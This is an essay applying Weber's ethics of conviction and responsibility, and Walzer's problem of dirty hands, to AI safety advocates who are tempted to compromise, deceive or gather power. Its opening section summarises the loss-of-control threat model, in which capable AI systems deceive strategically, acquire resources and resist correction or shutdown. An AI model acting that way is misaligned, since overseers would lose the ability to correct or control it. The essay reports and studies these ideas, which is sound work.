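# Dirty hands and the ethic of responsibility in AI safety advocacy

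## Who AI safety advocates are and what they are tempted to do

AI safety advocates work to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through jobs at AI companies, government, philanthropy and protest. Some of them believe that the technology may kill or disempower humanity, which raises the question of how far they may compromise, deceive or gather power to prevent a disaster. Political thinkers have argued over the same question in other settings for centuries. The two most relevant here are the German sociologist Max Weber and the American political theorist Michael Walzer. In 1919, Weber contrasted acting on principle with taking responsibility for the foreseeable results of one's actions. In 1973, Walzer gave the name "dirty hands" to acts that are right on the whole but still wrong.

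### The fear of catastrophe

Most of these advocates fear loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control, with no clear path to regaining it. People might cede control passively, or a system might actively undermine their attempts to restrain it. The argument for the second possibility is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off, so a capable system with a goal its makers did not intend would have reason to acquire resources and resist correction. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Experiments support it only weakly so far. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties that such a system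 would need, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence and not a probability. Most of the studies used artificial settings that may not resemble real use, and they tested systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from the grade about stronger systems.

Experts' estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate of 20% by Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award. It also cites Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25% for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization",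 which could include more than loss of control. Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree, and their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people can always turn off, and thought the catastrophic risks overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The least worried knew least about safety research, but the most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so neither group can dismiss the other as simply ignorant. Experts' estimates also depend on how fast AI progresses. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their median was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if AI can match or surpass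 the best humans by 2030.

How widely researchers share the fear depends on what one asks them. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, a gap which suggests that a minority gave very high numbers. In mid-2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name the one thing that worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a comparable disaster, and 4% named alignment and control, while malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew about 10%, according to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). O’Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities hides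 how uncertain researchers are. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its figure by pointing out that three of four versions of the question produced a median of 5% and the fourth produced 10%. Both surveys can be right, since a person may give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. An advocate therefore cannot honestly claim that the whole profession shares the alarm, though the surveys also give critics no grounds for calling it a fringe delusion.

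### What each role allows

A researcher inside an AI company can study models before release and change how the company trains and tests them. Outsiders see much less. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers keep much of what they know about their products proprietary, and commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share their risk assessments. But the company can also dismiss the researcher. In *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem*, Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher (2022) recall the ethicist Timnit Gebru, whom Google seemingly forced out after she wrote about the dangers of large language models. A chief executive has far more freedom. Amodei builds AI and also warns about it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he criticises both "doomerism", his term for a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk, and calls for extreme action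 without the evidence to justify it.

Board members have formal authority over the people who run the company. In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano to its own board and its nonprofit's board. He also joined the nonprofit board's safety and security committee, which works on the for-profit company's safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*. Christiano had earlier led research at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), founded an independent research organisation and advised the US government's centre for AI standards. One person can hold most of the roles over a career, and may well carry loyalties from one post into the next.

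Outside evaluators test models but are not employed by the developer, so the public has more reason to trust their verdicts. Uuk and colleagues urge governments to support this kind of independent testing. But an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a motive to stay on good terms with it.

Policy advisers can influence rules that apply to many companies. In October 2024 the European Commission appointed Bengio to chair one of the working groups on its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?*, a critical review of assumptions about existential risk. The code lists loss of control among four systemic risks that require assessment. But advisers have no vote, and governments can ignore their advice.

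Donors decide which other advocates can afford to do the work. The funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). Giving money can limit a donor's career options. When Neyman asked readers to donate to a political candidate in *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, he told those who might want to work in government to consider their career prospects first.

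Protesters need nobody's permission and can condemn the whole enterprise, including the companies where other advocates work. Sætra and colleagues grant that people who stay outside the system keep a clear conscience, but warn that those with the power to change things may see these outsiders as cranks or nuisances.

### Three doubtful means

Compromise means settling for less than one thinks right, or working with people whose conduct one thinks wrong, to keep some influence. Suppose a researcher believes that a new model needs six more months of testing. Her company offers three weeks and money for a monitoring team, and she signs the release form. Companies can face a similar choice. Anthropic has ruled out the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and a writer in Scientific American asked whether a firm founded to prevent AI catastrophe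 can keep to those limits once its systems run inside classified military networks.

Deception means leading people to believe something you think is false. For example, an adviser might think human extinction is a serious possibility but tell a minister that she is only worried about cybercrime, because the last person who mentioned extinction never got a second meeting.

The third means, gathering power, can be done without saying anything false. A hypothetical donor openly funds six policy institutes and asks each to take one of his friends onto its board. Years later, a government draws up a list of independent experts, and most of them owe their posts to him. He has broken no law, but he has a say over public policy that no voter gave him.

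### How far results can justify them

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results overall. About eight billion people are alive, so an act that lowers the probability of everyone's death by a hundredth of a percentage point saves 800,000 lives in expectation (8,000,000,000 × 0.0001), not counting future generations. The adviser's lie to the minister looks trivial beside that figure. This is true even if the danger is small, because a fall from 1% to 0.99% saves as many lives in expectation as a fall from 50% to 49.99%. But the argument requires some reason to think that this particular lie would lower the risk by roughly that amount, and the surveys don't provide one, since they only collect estimates of how large the danger is. If the lie came out, it could raise the risk by making the next honest warning easier to dismiss. A careful consequentialist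 might therefore tell the truth, but only because they expected honesty to have better results.

Many people think the duty to be honest is stronger than this. A moral constraint is a rule, such as the one against lying, that limits what a person may do even for good results. Absolutists hold that some constraints have no exceptions, whatever the cost. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant all took that view of lying, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts. Absolutists can still care about results, because prohibitions are only part of their ethic and leave many choices open. On this view the adviser may choose which of her worries to raise, or decline to answer, but she may not tell the minister that cybercrime is her only worry.

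Threshold deontology is a middle view between consequentialism and absolutism. It holds that a moral constraint applies against ordinary gains but gives way when keeping it would allow a harm above some threshold. In rough terms, suppose a lie does harm *h* and prevents harm *H*. A consequentialist lies whenever *H* is greater than *h*, an absolutist never lies, and a threshold deontologist lies only when *H* exceeds some level *T*, which is well above *h*. For example, most people would accept lying to a murderer to protect an innocent person.

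It is hard to say where *T* lies and what counts as reaching it. A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, but it also leaves a 99% chance that the liar has broken a serious rule to stop something that was not going to happen. If only expected harm counts, almost every act against extinction risk meets the threshold and the constraint rules out very little. If only near-certain harm counts, the constraint binds an advocate who gives catastrophe a 20% chance as tightly as one who thinks it impossible. Advocates who accept the threshold view therefore need to say how the probability of harm counts, as well as its size.

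### Why look to political philosophy

Political philosophers have long studied people who make decisions whose consequences others bear. A private person who keeps a promise despite serious harm usually suffers much of that harm herself, but when a head of government refuses to lie or bargain, the citizens may suffer. Some thinkers have therefore allowed rulers to do what they would forbid to anyone else. Machiavelli wrote that a prince "must learn how not to be good". The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought that politicians commonly have to mislead people, break promises and form temporary coalitions with distasteful people.

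Advocates may regularly do much of what is on that list, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry doubts that everything on it is wrong in all circumstances. Its example is a politician who gives a ministry to a competent coalition partner over a better-qualified colleague, which is disappointing for the colleague but hardly immoral. Some of the bargains that advocates strike may be no worse. The entry also leaves open whether dirty hands belong mainly to politics or also occur in other areas of life. The answer matters for advocates. An elected leader was chosen by voters who can remove her, while a company researcher or a donor acts for humanity without humanity having asked, so any special permission that comes with public office may not extend to them.

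Very few writers have explicitly applied Weber or Walzer to AI safety. The closest work on dirty hands is by Sætra and colleagues, who ask whether critics of large technology companies should accept those companies' jobs, money and platforms. They favour combining inside and outside work, and particularly emphasise government regulation. But they are concerned with harms such as surveillance and the effects of social media, and they mention neither Weber nor Walzer. In the closest work on Weber, *Responsibility and ultimate ends*, Pellizzoni applies Weber's two ethics to innovation and argues that they differ above all in how they relate to the unforeseeable. AI safety advocates face a similar difficulty, because they must act on a danger that nobody has yet seen, but Pellizzoni writes about innovation in general. Weber died in 1920, and Walzer based his account on politicians and wartime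 leaders. Any verdict on an AI company or campaign in their terms is therefore an inference from the theory, unless it is attributed to a named writer.

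## Weber's two ethics: conviction and responsibility

Weber first gave *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as a lecture to students on 28 January 1919 in a small theatre in Munich. The headnote to the much-reprinted English translation by Hans Gerth and C. Wright Mills wrongly describes it as a 1918 speech at Munich University. According to the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities' *Max Weber*, the hosts were a league of students and former students who did not belong to the fraternities, and they held the event outside the university. They had planned a series on intellectual work as a calling. The subtitle of the first edition, *Geistige Arbeit als Beruf* (1919), still referred to four lectures, but only two seem to have taken place, both by Weber.

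Germany was in the middle of a revolution. The fighting had ended with an armistice in November, the Bavarian monarchy had fallen, and two weeks before the lecture militiamen in Berlin had killed the Communist leaders Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg after a failed uprising. A month after the lecture an assassin killed Kurt Eisner, the socialist prime minister of Bavaria, as History Today's *World Wide Weber* recounts. Weber had recommended the liberal politician Friedrich Naumann to give the lecture, but Naumann was ill, and some of the more radical students then suggested Eisner. Weber thought Eisner was a conviction politician "without any sense of the consequences of his actions". Tribe (2018), in *Max Weber’s “Science as a Vocation”*, thinks the students' suggestion may have persuaded Weber to speak after all.

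Weber was speaking to young people when many students wanted to change the world quickly, some through revolution and others through Christian pacifism. He argued with both groups. He named the pacifist Friedrich Wilhelm Foerster, a professor in Munich, and said that he esteemed Foerster's sincerity but rejected him completely as a politician. Within months, while the lecture was still being printed, anarchist and socialist revolutionaries took power in Munich and proclaimed a soviet republic. By early May, troops had crushed the communist government that followed it. That summer Weber testified in court on behalf of one of the republic's leaders, the playwright Ernst Toller.

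### What the two ethics are

A person who follows the ethic of conviction, which Gerth and Mills call the "ethic of ultimate ends", does what principle demands and takes no responsibility for the foreseeable results. Weber puts it in religious terms: "The Christian does rightly and leaves the results with the Lord." A person who follows the ethic of responsibility must "give an account of the foreseeable results" of what they do. Weber warns against equating the two ethics with irresponsibility and responsibility, or with principle and opportunism. People of conviction feel responsible for keeping a principle alive, and people of responsibility can have principles.

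In Weber's ethic of responsibility, people must answer for the foreseeable results of their actions, including those that come about through other people's faults. Weber says that a responsible politician allows for ordinary human failings and has no right to assume that people are good. If a plan works only when ministers are wise and rivals are honest, the planner must answer for what happens when they are not. An AI safety advocate who publicises how powerful the technology may become should therefore expect some investors to see this as a reason to build it faster. Nobody has to answer for results they could not have foreseen, and having to answer for results does not by itself require choosing whichever act has the best ones.

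Weber's example of conviction is a syndicalist, a socialist who wants workers to take over industry through strikes and union action. You can prove to him that his action will strengthen the reactionaries, worsen the oppression of his class and delay its rise, but this will make no impression on him, because he thinks it has no bearing on what he ought to do. If an act of pure conviction ends badly, he blames the world, other people's stupidity, or the God who made them that way. He sees his job as keeping the flame of protest burning. Weber calls such acts quite irrational when judged by their chance of success, and grants them value only as examples.

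### Why politicians must answer for results

Weber begins by defining politics in terms of the state. He argues that a state can be defined only by its means, because states have pursued almost every aim. A state successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory, and politics is the attempt to share in that power or to influence who has it. This definition covers many people besides officeholders. Weber counts anyone who votes, or who applauds or protests at a political meeting, as an "occasional" politician. On this view, an advocate who lobbies for a law on AI testing is engaged in politics, because courts and police would enforce it. A researcher who tests models inside a company is engaged in politics only in the loose sense in which a bank or a trade union has policies, which Weber sets aside.

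Weber says that under any ethics, people who want a good result must often accept morally dubious or at least dangerous means, and that no ethics can establish when, or how far, the result justifies them. His example is the Zimmerwald socialists, a revolutionary faction who by his account would have chosen several more years of world war followed by revolution over immediate peace without revolution. Weber thought any well-trained socialist knew that the revolution could achieve little, because a capitalist economy would re-emerge, only without its feudal remnants. He said that a firm socialist could still reject an end that requires such means.

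Results also tend to differ from intentions. Weber rejected Foerster's claim that only good can come from good and only evil from evil. He thought the whole of history refuted it, and called anyone who couldn't see this a political infant. He describes how good intentions can lead to bad results when a leader tries to establish justice by force. The leader needs followers and has to keep rewarding them, with loot and office but also with the pleasure of hating their opponents and feeling superior to them. The leader's achievements then depend on the followers' motives. After the victory, faith in the cause is reduced to stock phrases and the followers settle down to live off the spoils.

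Refusing to fight can also backfire. German pacifists had urged soldiers to lay down their arms to end the First World War and, with it, all wars. Weber replied that a peace without winners would have done far more to discredit war, because every nation would have asked what the fighting had been for. Instead, he predicted, the victors would profit and people would come to despise the peace. That prediction held up well in Germany, but his suggestion that those who gave up resistance were to blame for the outcome is much more doubtful.

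Weber concludes that anyone who enters politics must answer for the foreseeable results, including the effects on their own character. But if results so often differ from intentions, a person of conviction might reply that forecasts are worthless and principle is all we have. To answer this, Weber needs a distinction he never quite states, between details, which politicians can't foresee, and patterns, which they can, such as that armed followers will want rewards.

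Weber also thinks that people rarely hold to an ethic of conviction once they enter politics. Logically, the ethic requires them to refuse every morally dangerous means, but he says that people who have just preached love against violence suddenly call for one last act of violence to end all violence. He compares them to officers who told their troops before every offensive that it would be the last. The head of an AI company who argues that it must win the race to superintelligence so that the racing can stop would be making the same kind of promise. It could come true, but such promises have a poor record.

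### Why this is not plain consequentialism

Satkunanandan (2014), in *Max Weber and the Ethos of Politics beyond Calculation*, argues that Weber's ideal leader estimates consequences but does not reduce responsibility to calculation. She rejects what she calls the prevailing interpretation, which treats the ethic of responsibility as a form of consequentialism in which a politician puts morality aside and works out which means will work. In a later chapter, *Weber* (2015), she describes the error as thinking of one's duties like debts, which one can count, negotiate and pay off. Moral absolutists make this error when they believe that following the rule fulfils all their duties, and so do bureaucrats who rule without commitment to any cause.

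This helps explain why Weber's lecture oddly classes Christian pacifists together with violent revolutionaries. Satkunanandan argues that both believe the world follows a moral order, so they think they can know exactly what they owe and consider it settled once they have done it. A safety team at an AI company could fall into a similar habit if it ran every test in the company's published policy and considered the matter closed once the model passed, even though several members suspected that the tests missed the real danger.

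Pellizzoni (2018), in *Responsibility and ultimate ends in the age of the unforeseeable*, objects that such readings stretch the word "calculation". Weber used it for weighing ends, means and side effects against one another, as a business does with money, and people of conviction refuse to do this. Pellizzoni is probably right about the word, but there are two other reasons in the lecture to reject the consequentialist reading. First, consequentialists hold that results settle which means are justified, while Weber denies that any ethics can settle this. Second, he thinks the cause a politician serves is a matter of faith, which is why he asks politicians for passion as well as a sense of proportion. A forecast cannot supply that cause. So a responsible adviser may refuse to lie to a minister even if she expects the lie to work, but she may not then disclaim the consequences of refusing.

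### "Here I stand"

For most of the lecture Weber treats the two ethics as "irreconcilably opposed", but near the end he seems to change his mind. He first complains that nine out of ten conviction politicians are windbags, drunk on romantic sensations. He then says he is moved by a mature person who feels responsibility for consequences with heart and soul, and who at some point says, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Tradition attributes these words to Martin Luther, who refused to recant before the emperor in 1521. Weber thinks that anyone who is not spiritually dead could end up in that position. To that extent, he concludes, the two ethics are "not absolute contrasts but rather supplements", and only a person who has both can have a calling for politics.

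Scholars disagree about how to fit this passage with the rest. Starr (1999), in *The Structure of Max Weber's Ethic of Responsibility*, holds that the two ethics are mutually exclusive worldviews. According to Pellizzoni's survey of the literature, many others put responsibility first and keep conviction only as a source of goals. Pellizzoni objects that this removes the unconditional loyalty to a principle that makes it an ethic of conviction. He thinks Weber was describing a conflict that politicians live with every day, without offering a way out of it. This seems the best reading, because one person can answer for results throughout a career and still reach a limit they won't cross, even though no single decision can both depend on its results and ignore them.

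Suppose the researcher who accepted three weeks of testing instead of six months makes similar bargains over the next two models, because each time she gets something in return. For the fourth model the company offers three days, and she refuses to sign. She knows the company will probably release it anyway and that her successor may be easier to persuade. Weber's syndicalist would blame the company for whatever happens next, whereas she says it is partly her own fault and still refuses.

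Weber gives no rule for finding such a limit. He says that nobody can prescribe to another person which ethic to follow, or when, so the researcher can't learn from him whether she should have refused at the second model.

### Absolutists and violence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dirty hands finds Weber's contrast so stark that it confuses matters. Absolutists care about results too, and people who reject absolute rules need not think only about consequences. The contrast is sharp partly because Weber bases the ethic of conviction on an extreme case, the Sermon on the Mount, which he reads as an all-or-nothing demand to give away everything you have and never resist evil by force. Hardly anyone in AI safety lives by rules like these. An advocate who will never lie but otherwise plans carefully follows the ethic of conviction about lying and the ethic of responsibility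 about everything else.

Weber's discussion of truthfulness illustrates the problem. Some Germans thought an absolute duty of truth required their country to publish all its documents about the war, especially those that blamed Germany. Weber objected that one-sided publication would inflame passions and obscure the truth, and that only a thorough investigation by non-partisans could help. But someone who thinks lying is always wrong could agree, since declining to publish a document is not a lie. Weber was attacking a duty to disclose everything regardless of the effect, which is a much stranger principle than a ban on lying.

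The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also argues that Weber exaggerated the role of violence in politics, understandably given the times. Weber thinks politics has a special ethics because it uses force, but most politicians spend their days on budgets, appointments and speeches, and most AI safety advocates spend theirs on papers, grants and meetings. If violence is what makes politics morally dangerous, much of this work is no more morally dangerous than any other job.

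The neo-Weberian reply is that violence does moral damage well beyond the people it injures. On this account, someone who uses violence intends to harm a target and to remove the target's chance of escape or defence. This gives the attacker a power to destroy at will, which seldom stops at the target. A sniper who covers a doorway while waiting for one man has everyone who walks through it at her mercy, even if she lets them all pass. Drones searching a province for militants put the whole population in that position, and people change their behaviour to avoid looking like militants. A leader who authorises violence also gives weapons to subordinates, some of whom will be vengeful or careless.

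The leader weighs all this against the defence of a whole moral and legal order. Nobody can measure the worth of such an order using only its own values, so nobody can show that the good of defending it cancels the evil. Some wrong therefore probably remains even when the leader had no better choice. Because states rely so much on force, this will happen fairly often, not only in the worst emergencies.

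The reply explains well why even defensible violence leaves something to regret. It gives less support to the claim that politics consists mainly of violence, and it leaves open whether lies and broken promises dirty the hands in a similar way, perhaps because they too give one person an unfair power over another. In AI safety, it applies most directly to enforcement. An advocate who calls for an international ban on training the largest models, with air strikes on data centres as a last resort, asks governments to hold this kind of power over everyone who lives or works nearby. A tester who reports a flaw in a model does not ask for such power. Most advocates of regulation fall between the two, because they want fines, which depend on police to deal with those who refuse to pay.

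### Protesters and insiders

A few hypothetical cases, judged by Weber's definitions, suggest that people in AI safety can't be sorted by role into the ethics of conviction and responsibility. Someone might sort them this way by assuming that protesters act to keep a conviction alive and that insiders compromise because they are thinking about results.

Two protesters who block the entrance to an AI company and receive the same fine may be following different ethics. One has read about earlier campaigns, expects the arrests to make the news, and thinks the coverage will make legislators more willing to require safety tests. She knows she might annoy the public and has decided to stop if polls turn against her cause. She may be wrong on every point, but she is following the ethic of responsibility because she is acting on a forecast and accepts that she must answer for it. The man sitting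 next to her is following the ethic of conviction. He would be there whatever the polls showed, because he believes that nobody should build a machine that could kill everyone and he refuses to stand by.

Insiders can be just as indifferent to results. An engineer on a company's safety team might write papers that help his employer recruit staff, reassure regulators and sell a more reliable product, and the profits might pay for a larger and more dangerous model. If a friend pointed this out, he might answer that he only does safety work and that the rest is up to management. The syndicalist makes the same excuse, that his own act is pure and other people are to blame for its results. The ethic of responsibility would require the engineer to count the larger model among the results of his work, because he could foresee it.

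He might still decide to stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a comparable choice that aid agencies faced in refugee camps in the Congo. Armed factions exploited the agencies' food and medicine, so staying helped to prolong the conflict, while leaving meant abandoning people who were suffering. An agency can defend either decision, but only if it has taken the factions into account.

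Some insiders follow neither ethic. One stays because he enjoys being close to power, and another just follows procedure. Their moderation may look like responsibility from the outside, but they have no cause whose results they would answer for.

No evidence about results would change the syndicalist's mind, so a more useful test is to ask protesters and insiders what evidence would make them stop or resign. The test is easy to cheat, probably more so for the insider, whose salary depends on the answer and who can nearly always predict that his replacement would be worse. If his forecasts have never counted in favour of leaving, he is probably not using them to decide. He could guard against this by writing down, before he takes the job, what would make him quit.

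Pellizzoni argues that the ethic of responsibility applies only where people can reliably estimate the consequences of their actions, and that where they can't, following a principle may be the only rational way to act. He gives the example of shoppers who boycott sweatshop clothes without knowing whether this will improve conditions or put the workers out of a job. They do what they think is right and trust that it will help. Experts disagree so widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe that advocates might feel they are in the same position, and fall back on a principle such as never building what nobody knows how to control. But Pellizzoni also warns that if good intentions are enough to justify an action, they can excuse almost anything, and that innovators already plead that nobody could have foreseen the harm they caused. Both protesters and AI companies could make that plea.

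Some consequences of advocacy are much easier to foresee than others. Nobody can say how much one blockade or one safety paper changes the chance of extinction. But it is easy to foresee that a company will quote its safety team in its advertising. A speaker who tells an angry crowd that AI executives are murderers can also foresee that someone in it may act on the words. Advocates who accept the ethic of responsibility have to answer for results like these, however uncertain they are about the catastrophe itself.

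## Walzer's dirty hands: acts that are right and still wrong

Weber thinks a responsible politician may have to use morally dubious means, and he admires the one who finally refuses. He does not say at what point a politician should refuse, or settle whether one who goes ahead for good reasons has done wrong. Walzer (1973) complains about the first omission in a footnote to *Political Action* and spends most of the article on the second question. He argues that a politician can do exactly the right thing and still be guilty of a wrong for doing it.

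Walzer's article came out of a dispute among philosophers about the rules of war. Thomas Nagel had suggested that someone forced to choose between upholding an important principle and averting a disaster might do wrong either way. R. B. Brandt and R. M. Hare, both utilitarians, who judge acts by their effects on people's well-being, thought that careful enough reasoning would always find a right answer. Walzer sided with Nagel. According to *50 Years of Dirty Hands* (Nick and de Wijze, 2023), a survey of the debate, he was thinking partly of the French war in Algeria and the use of torture there. He took the phrase "dirty hands" from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently, and Walzer thought nobody could.

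### The ward boss and the hidden bombs

Walzer imagines a decent man running for office in an election he ought to win. To win, he must make a deal with a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who can deliver votes, that involves granting school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate will hardly discuss it. Walzer isn't interested in the case where he merely finds the boss repulsive, but he may have better reasons. Some of his supporters back him because they think he would never make such a deal. He may suspect that he is tempted for the sake of his own career, or fear that bargains like this will later stop him from doing what he is campaigning for. Or he might just think the deal is dishonest. Even so, Walzer believes that the supporters should hope he makes it, and that they want him in particular to make it because he has scruples about it. Walzer also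 thinks that someone who wants to win without getting his hands dirty should not have run.

In the other, more dramatic case, a politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war that he has always opposed, and he travels to the colonial capital to negotiate with the rebels. Bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city, set to go off within twenty-four hours. His side has captured a rebel leader who knows, "or probably knows", where the bombs are. The politician orders the man tortured, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so angrily during his campaign.

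Walzer thinks a politician who has dirtied his hands should feel more than the sadness Augustine attributed to a soldier who kills in a just war. Augustine did not believe the soldier had done wrong, whereas the politician believes he himself has, and so do many of the people who voted for him. Basil, a fourth-century bishop, came closer to Walzer's view when he suggested that soldiers who had killed, though not murderers, should perhaps stay away from communion for three years. Walzer says the politician's willingness to admit his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is good enough for politics and not too good for it.

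### From five premises to a paradox

Set out in steps, Walzer's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some kinds of act, such as torture, betrayal and deceit, are wrong in themselves. We don't work out afresh each time whether they are.
2. People who take public office, or seek it for a good cause, become responsible for what happens to those they serve.
3. Sometimes they can meet that responsibility only by doing one of these acts.
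4. When enough is at stake, it is right on the whole to do it.
5. The rule they break still stands, and a good reason for breaking it does not make them innocent.

On Walzer's view, a politician can do what he ought to do and still be guilty of it. Walzer asks, "how can it be wrong to do what is right?" Absolutists avoid this puzzle by denying that high stakes could ever make torture right. Most other critics deny that the broken rule still applies, in which case the politician has simply made a hard decision well.

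These premises aren't specific to politics, and Walzer allows that people can get dirty hands in private life too. He thinks the problem is worse in politics because politicians claim to act for us while also serving themselves, and because they rule over us and use violence. They also compete with people who are ready to lie for power, and those people set the terms of the competition. The rest of us probably have a right to avoid jobs in which we might have to do terrible things. Walzer compares this to the legal right not to incriminate oneself. Someone who runs for office has given up some of that protection. In later work he restricted dirty hands to cases where the survival of a whole community is threatened, a much narrower view than the ward boss case suggests.

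### Three guilty politicians

If the politician is guilty, he has to live with it somehow, and Walzer compares three accounts of how.

Machiavelli's prince does terrible things to found or reform a republic, as when Romulus murdered his brother and Numa lied to the people. The prince gets power and glory if he succeeds, but nothing if he does bad things badly, however good his intentions. Walzer rejects the common reading of Machiavelli, that success makes such acts good. On that reading the prince would only have to learn a more roundabout way of being good, whereas Machiavelli claims to teach him "how not to be good". Walzer regrets that Machiavelli gives no hint of what the prince thinks of himself afterwards.

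On Walzer's reading, Weber's politician is a tragic hero who knows that he is giving up his soul, chooses politics anyway and suffers for it ever after. Walzer wants politicians to have some such inner life but doesn't trust it, since the politician decides for himself how much he should suffer and nobody else can check that he does. He may be a hypocrite, or he may enjoy the pain. Walzer's portrait draws on the last pages of Weber's lecture and gives less weight to Weber's demand that politicians account for the foreseeable results of their actions, which they could do in public.

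In Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, Russian terrorists kill a tsarist official and accept that they must die for it. They go to the scaffold happy because the execution wipes out their guilt. Walzer finds this extreme but prefers it to the other two. He compares the assassins to people who commit civil disobedience, breaking a law because they think they should and then accepting the punishment. A politician with dirty hands, he writes, "commits a determinate crime, and he must pay a determinate penalty." To set the penalty, other people have to examine what he did.

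### The missing executioner

Walzer wants the penalty to be public for three reasons. It confirms that the act was wrong, as punishment does for other crimes. It also limits guilt, because a politician who has been punished can go back to being a decent person, and Walzer would rather not be ruled by people who believe they have lost their souls. Finally, a known penalty should discourage politicians from breaking rules quickly or often, which matters because they can never be sure that breaking a rule will bring the result they hope for.

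Although the state punishes protesters who break the law for moral reasons, Walzer can think of no authority, except a priest in the confessional, that could punish politicians who break moral rules for reasons of state, usually while acting as officials. He leaves the punishment to citizens, who can at least try to "deny power and glory to the greatest liars". He ends by adding that citizens will get their own hands dirty when they punish politicians.

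Courts sometimes punish such acts. In *Dirty Hands Defended*, Eggert (2023) recalls the case of Wolfgang Daschner, deputy police chief of Frankfurt, who in 2002 ordered his officers to threaten a kidnapper with torture. The man had abducted an eleven-year-old boy four days earlier and would not say where he was. Daschner feared the boy was about to die, but the boy was already dead. In 2004 a court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning and a suspended fine. The court called the threat a crime and took the reason for it into account, which is close to what Walzer had in mind. But Daschner was a policeman under a working legal system, and a head of government who controls the police is much harder to put on trial.

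Many philosophers who accept the idea of dirty hands still reject the penalty. Neil Levy argues, as Nick and de Wijze report, that blame requires a real chance to act morally, which the politician did not have. They also report Tamar Meisels's argument that it is wrong to punish people for doing what we wanted them to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that it would be hypocritical to shame one person while everyone else enjoys the benefits. Cristina Roadevin would instead offer forgiveness that condemns the act and recognises the good it did. Peter Digeser worries that this would make it too easy for politicians to pass off immoral acts as necessary.

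These objections are strong against a prison sentence but weaker against making the politician disclose what he did, apologise to the victims and compensate them, since none of that requires anyone to think he should have acted differently. These measures do require the public to find out, and Richard Bellamy thinks politicians should keep such acts quiet so that citizens don't lose faith in liberal democracy. But a politician who hides them has what Dennis Thompson in 1987 called "doubly dirty hands", because he has also stopped citizens from holding him to account.

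### Is it simply the lesser evil?

The philosopher Kai Nielsen thinks the politician isn't guilty. In *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), he asks whether people who take horrible measures to avoid even worse evils commit moral crimes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he calls the whole idea of dirty hands a conceptual confusion. In his view, someone who faces two evils should choose the lesser, and does nothing wrong by choosing it. That person will probably feel guilty, but feeling guilty is different from being guilty. A careful driver who kills a child that ran into the road may feel guilty for years, even though she isn't.

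De Wijze (2022), in *Are ‘Dirty Hands’ Possible?*, reconstructs the reasoning behind this objection before he answers it. To call an act right is to say that the considerations for it outweigh all those against it. The harm to the prisoner is already counted among the considerations against torture. If the considerations for torture still outweigh those against it, then torture is right, and to call it wrong as well is to claim that the considerations against it also outweigh those for it.

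Other critics use deontic logic, the logic of obligation. Suppose the politician ought to save the residents (S), ought to leave the prisoner unharmed (P), and cannot do both. One principle holds that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both, so he ought to do S and P together. Another principle holds that you ought to do only what you can. He can't do S and P together, so it is false that he ought to. In symbols, with O for "ought to" and C for "can":

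- O(S) and O(P) together give O(S & P).
- ¬C(S & P) gives ¬O(S & P).

The two results contradict each other. The critics trust both principles, so they conclude that he never had both duties in the first place.

De Wijze replies that the principles assume what is in dispute, because anyone who accepts that we ought to do only what we can has already ruled out unavoidable wrongdoing. He draws an analogy with chess, where the rules forbid a player to leave the king in check. A player in checkmate cannot obey that rule, but nobody concludes that checkmate is impossible. He admits that the analogy is limited, because a player in checkmate stops playing, while the politician still has to act.

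Eggert has a simpler answer. Whether the politician should give the order and whether he wrongs the prisoner by giving it are separate questions, so answering "yes" to both is not a contradiction. She uses the example of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. If diverting it is permissible, that is because it saves more lives, not because the one person has given up or lost his right not to be killed. He still has that right, and whoever diverts the trolley infringes it.

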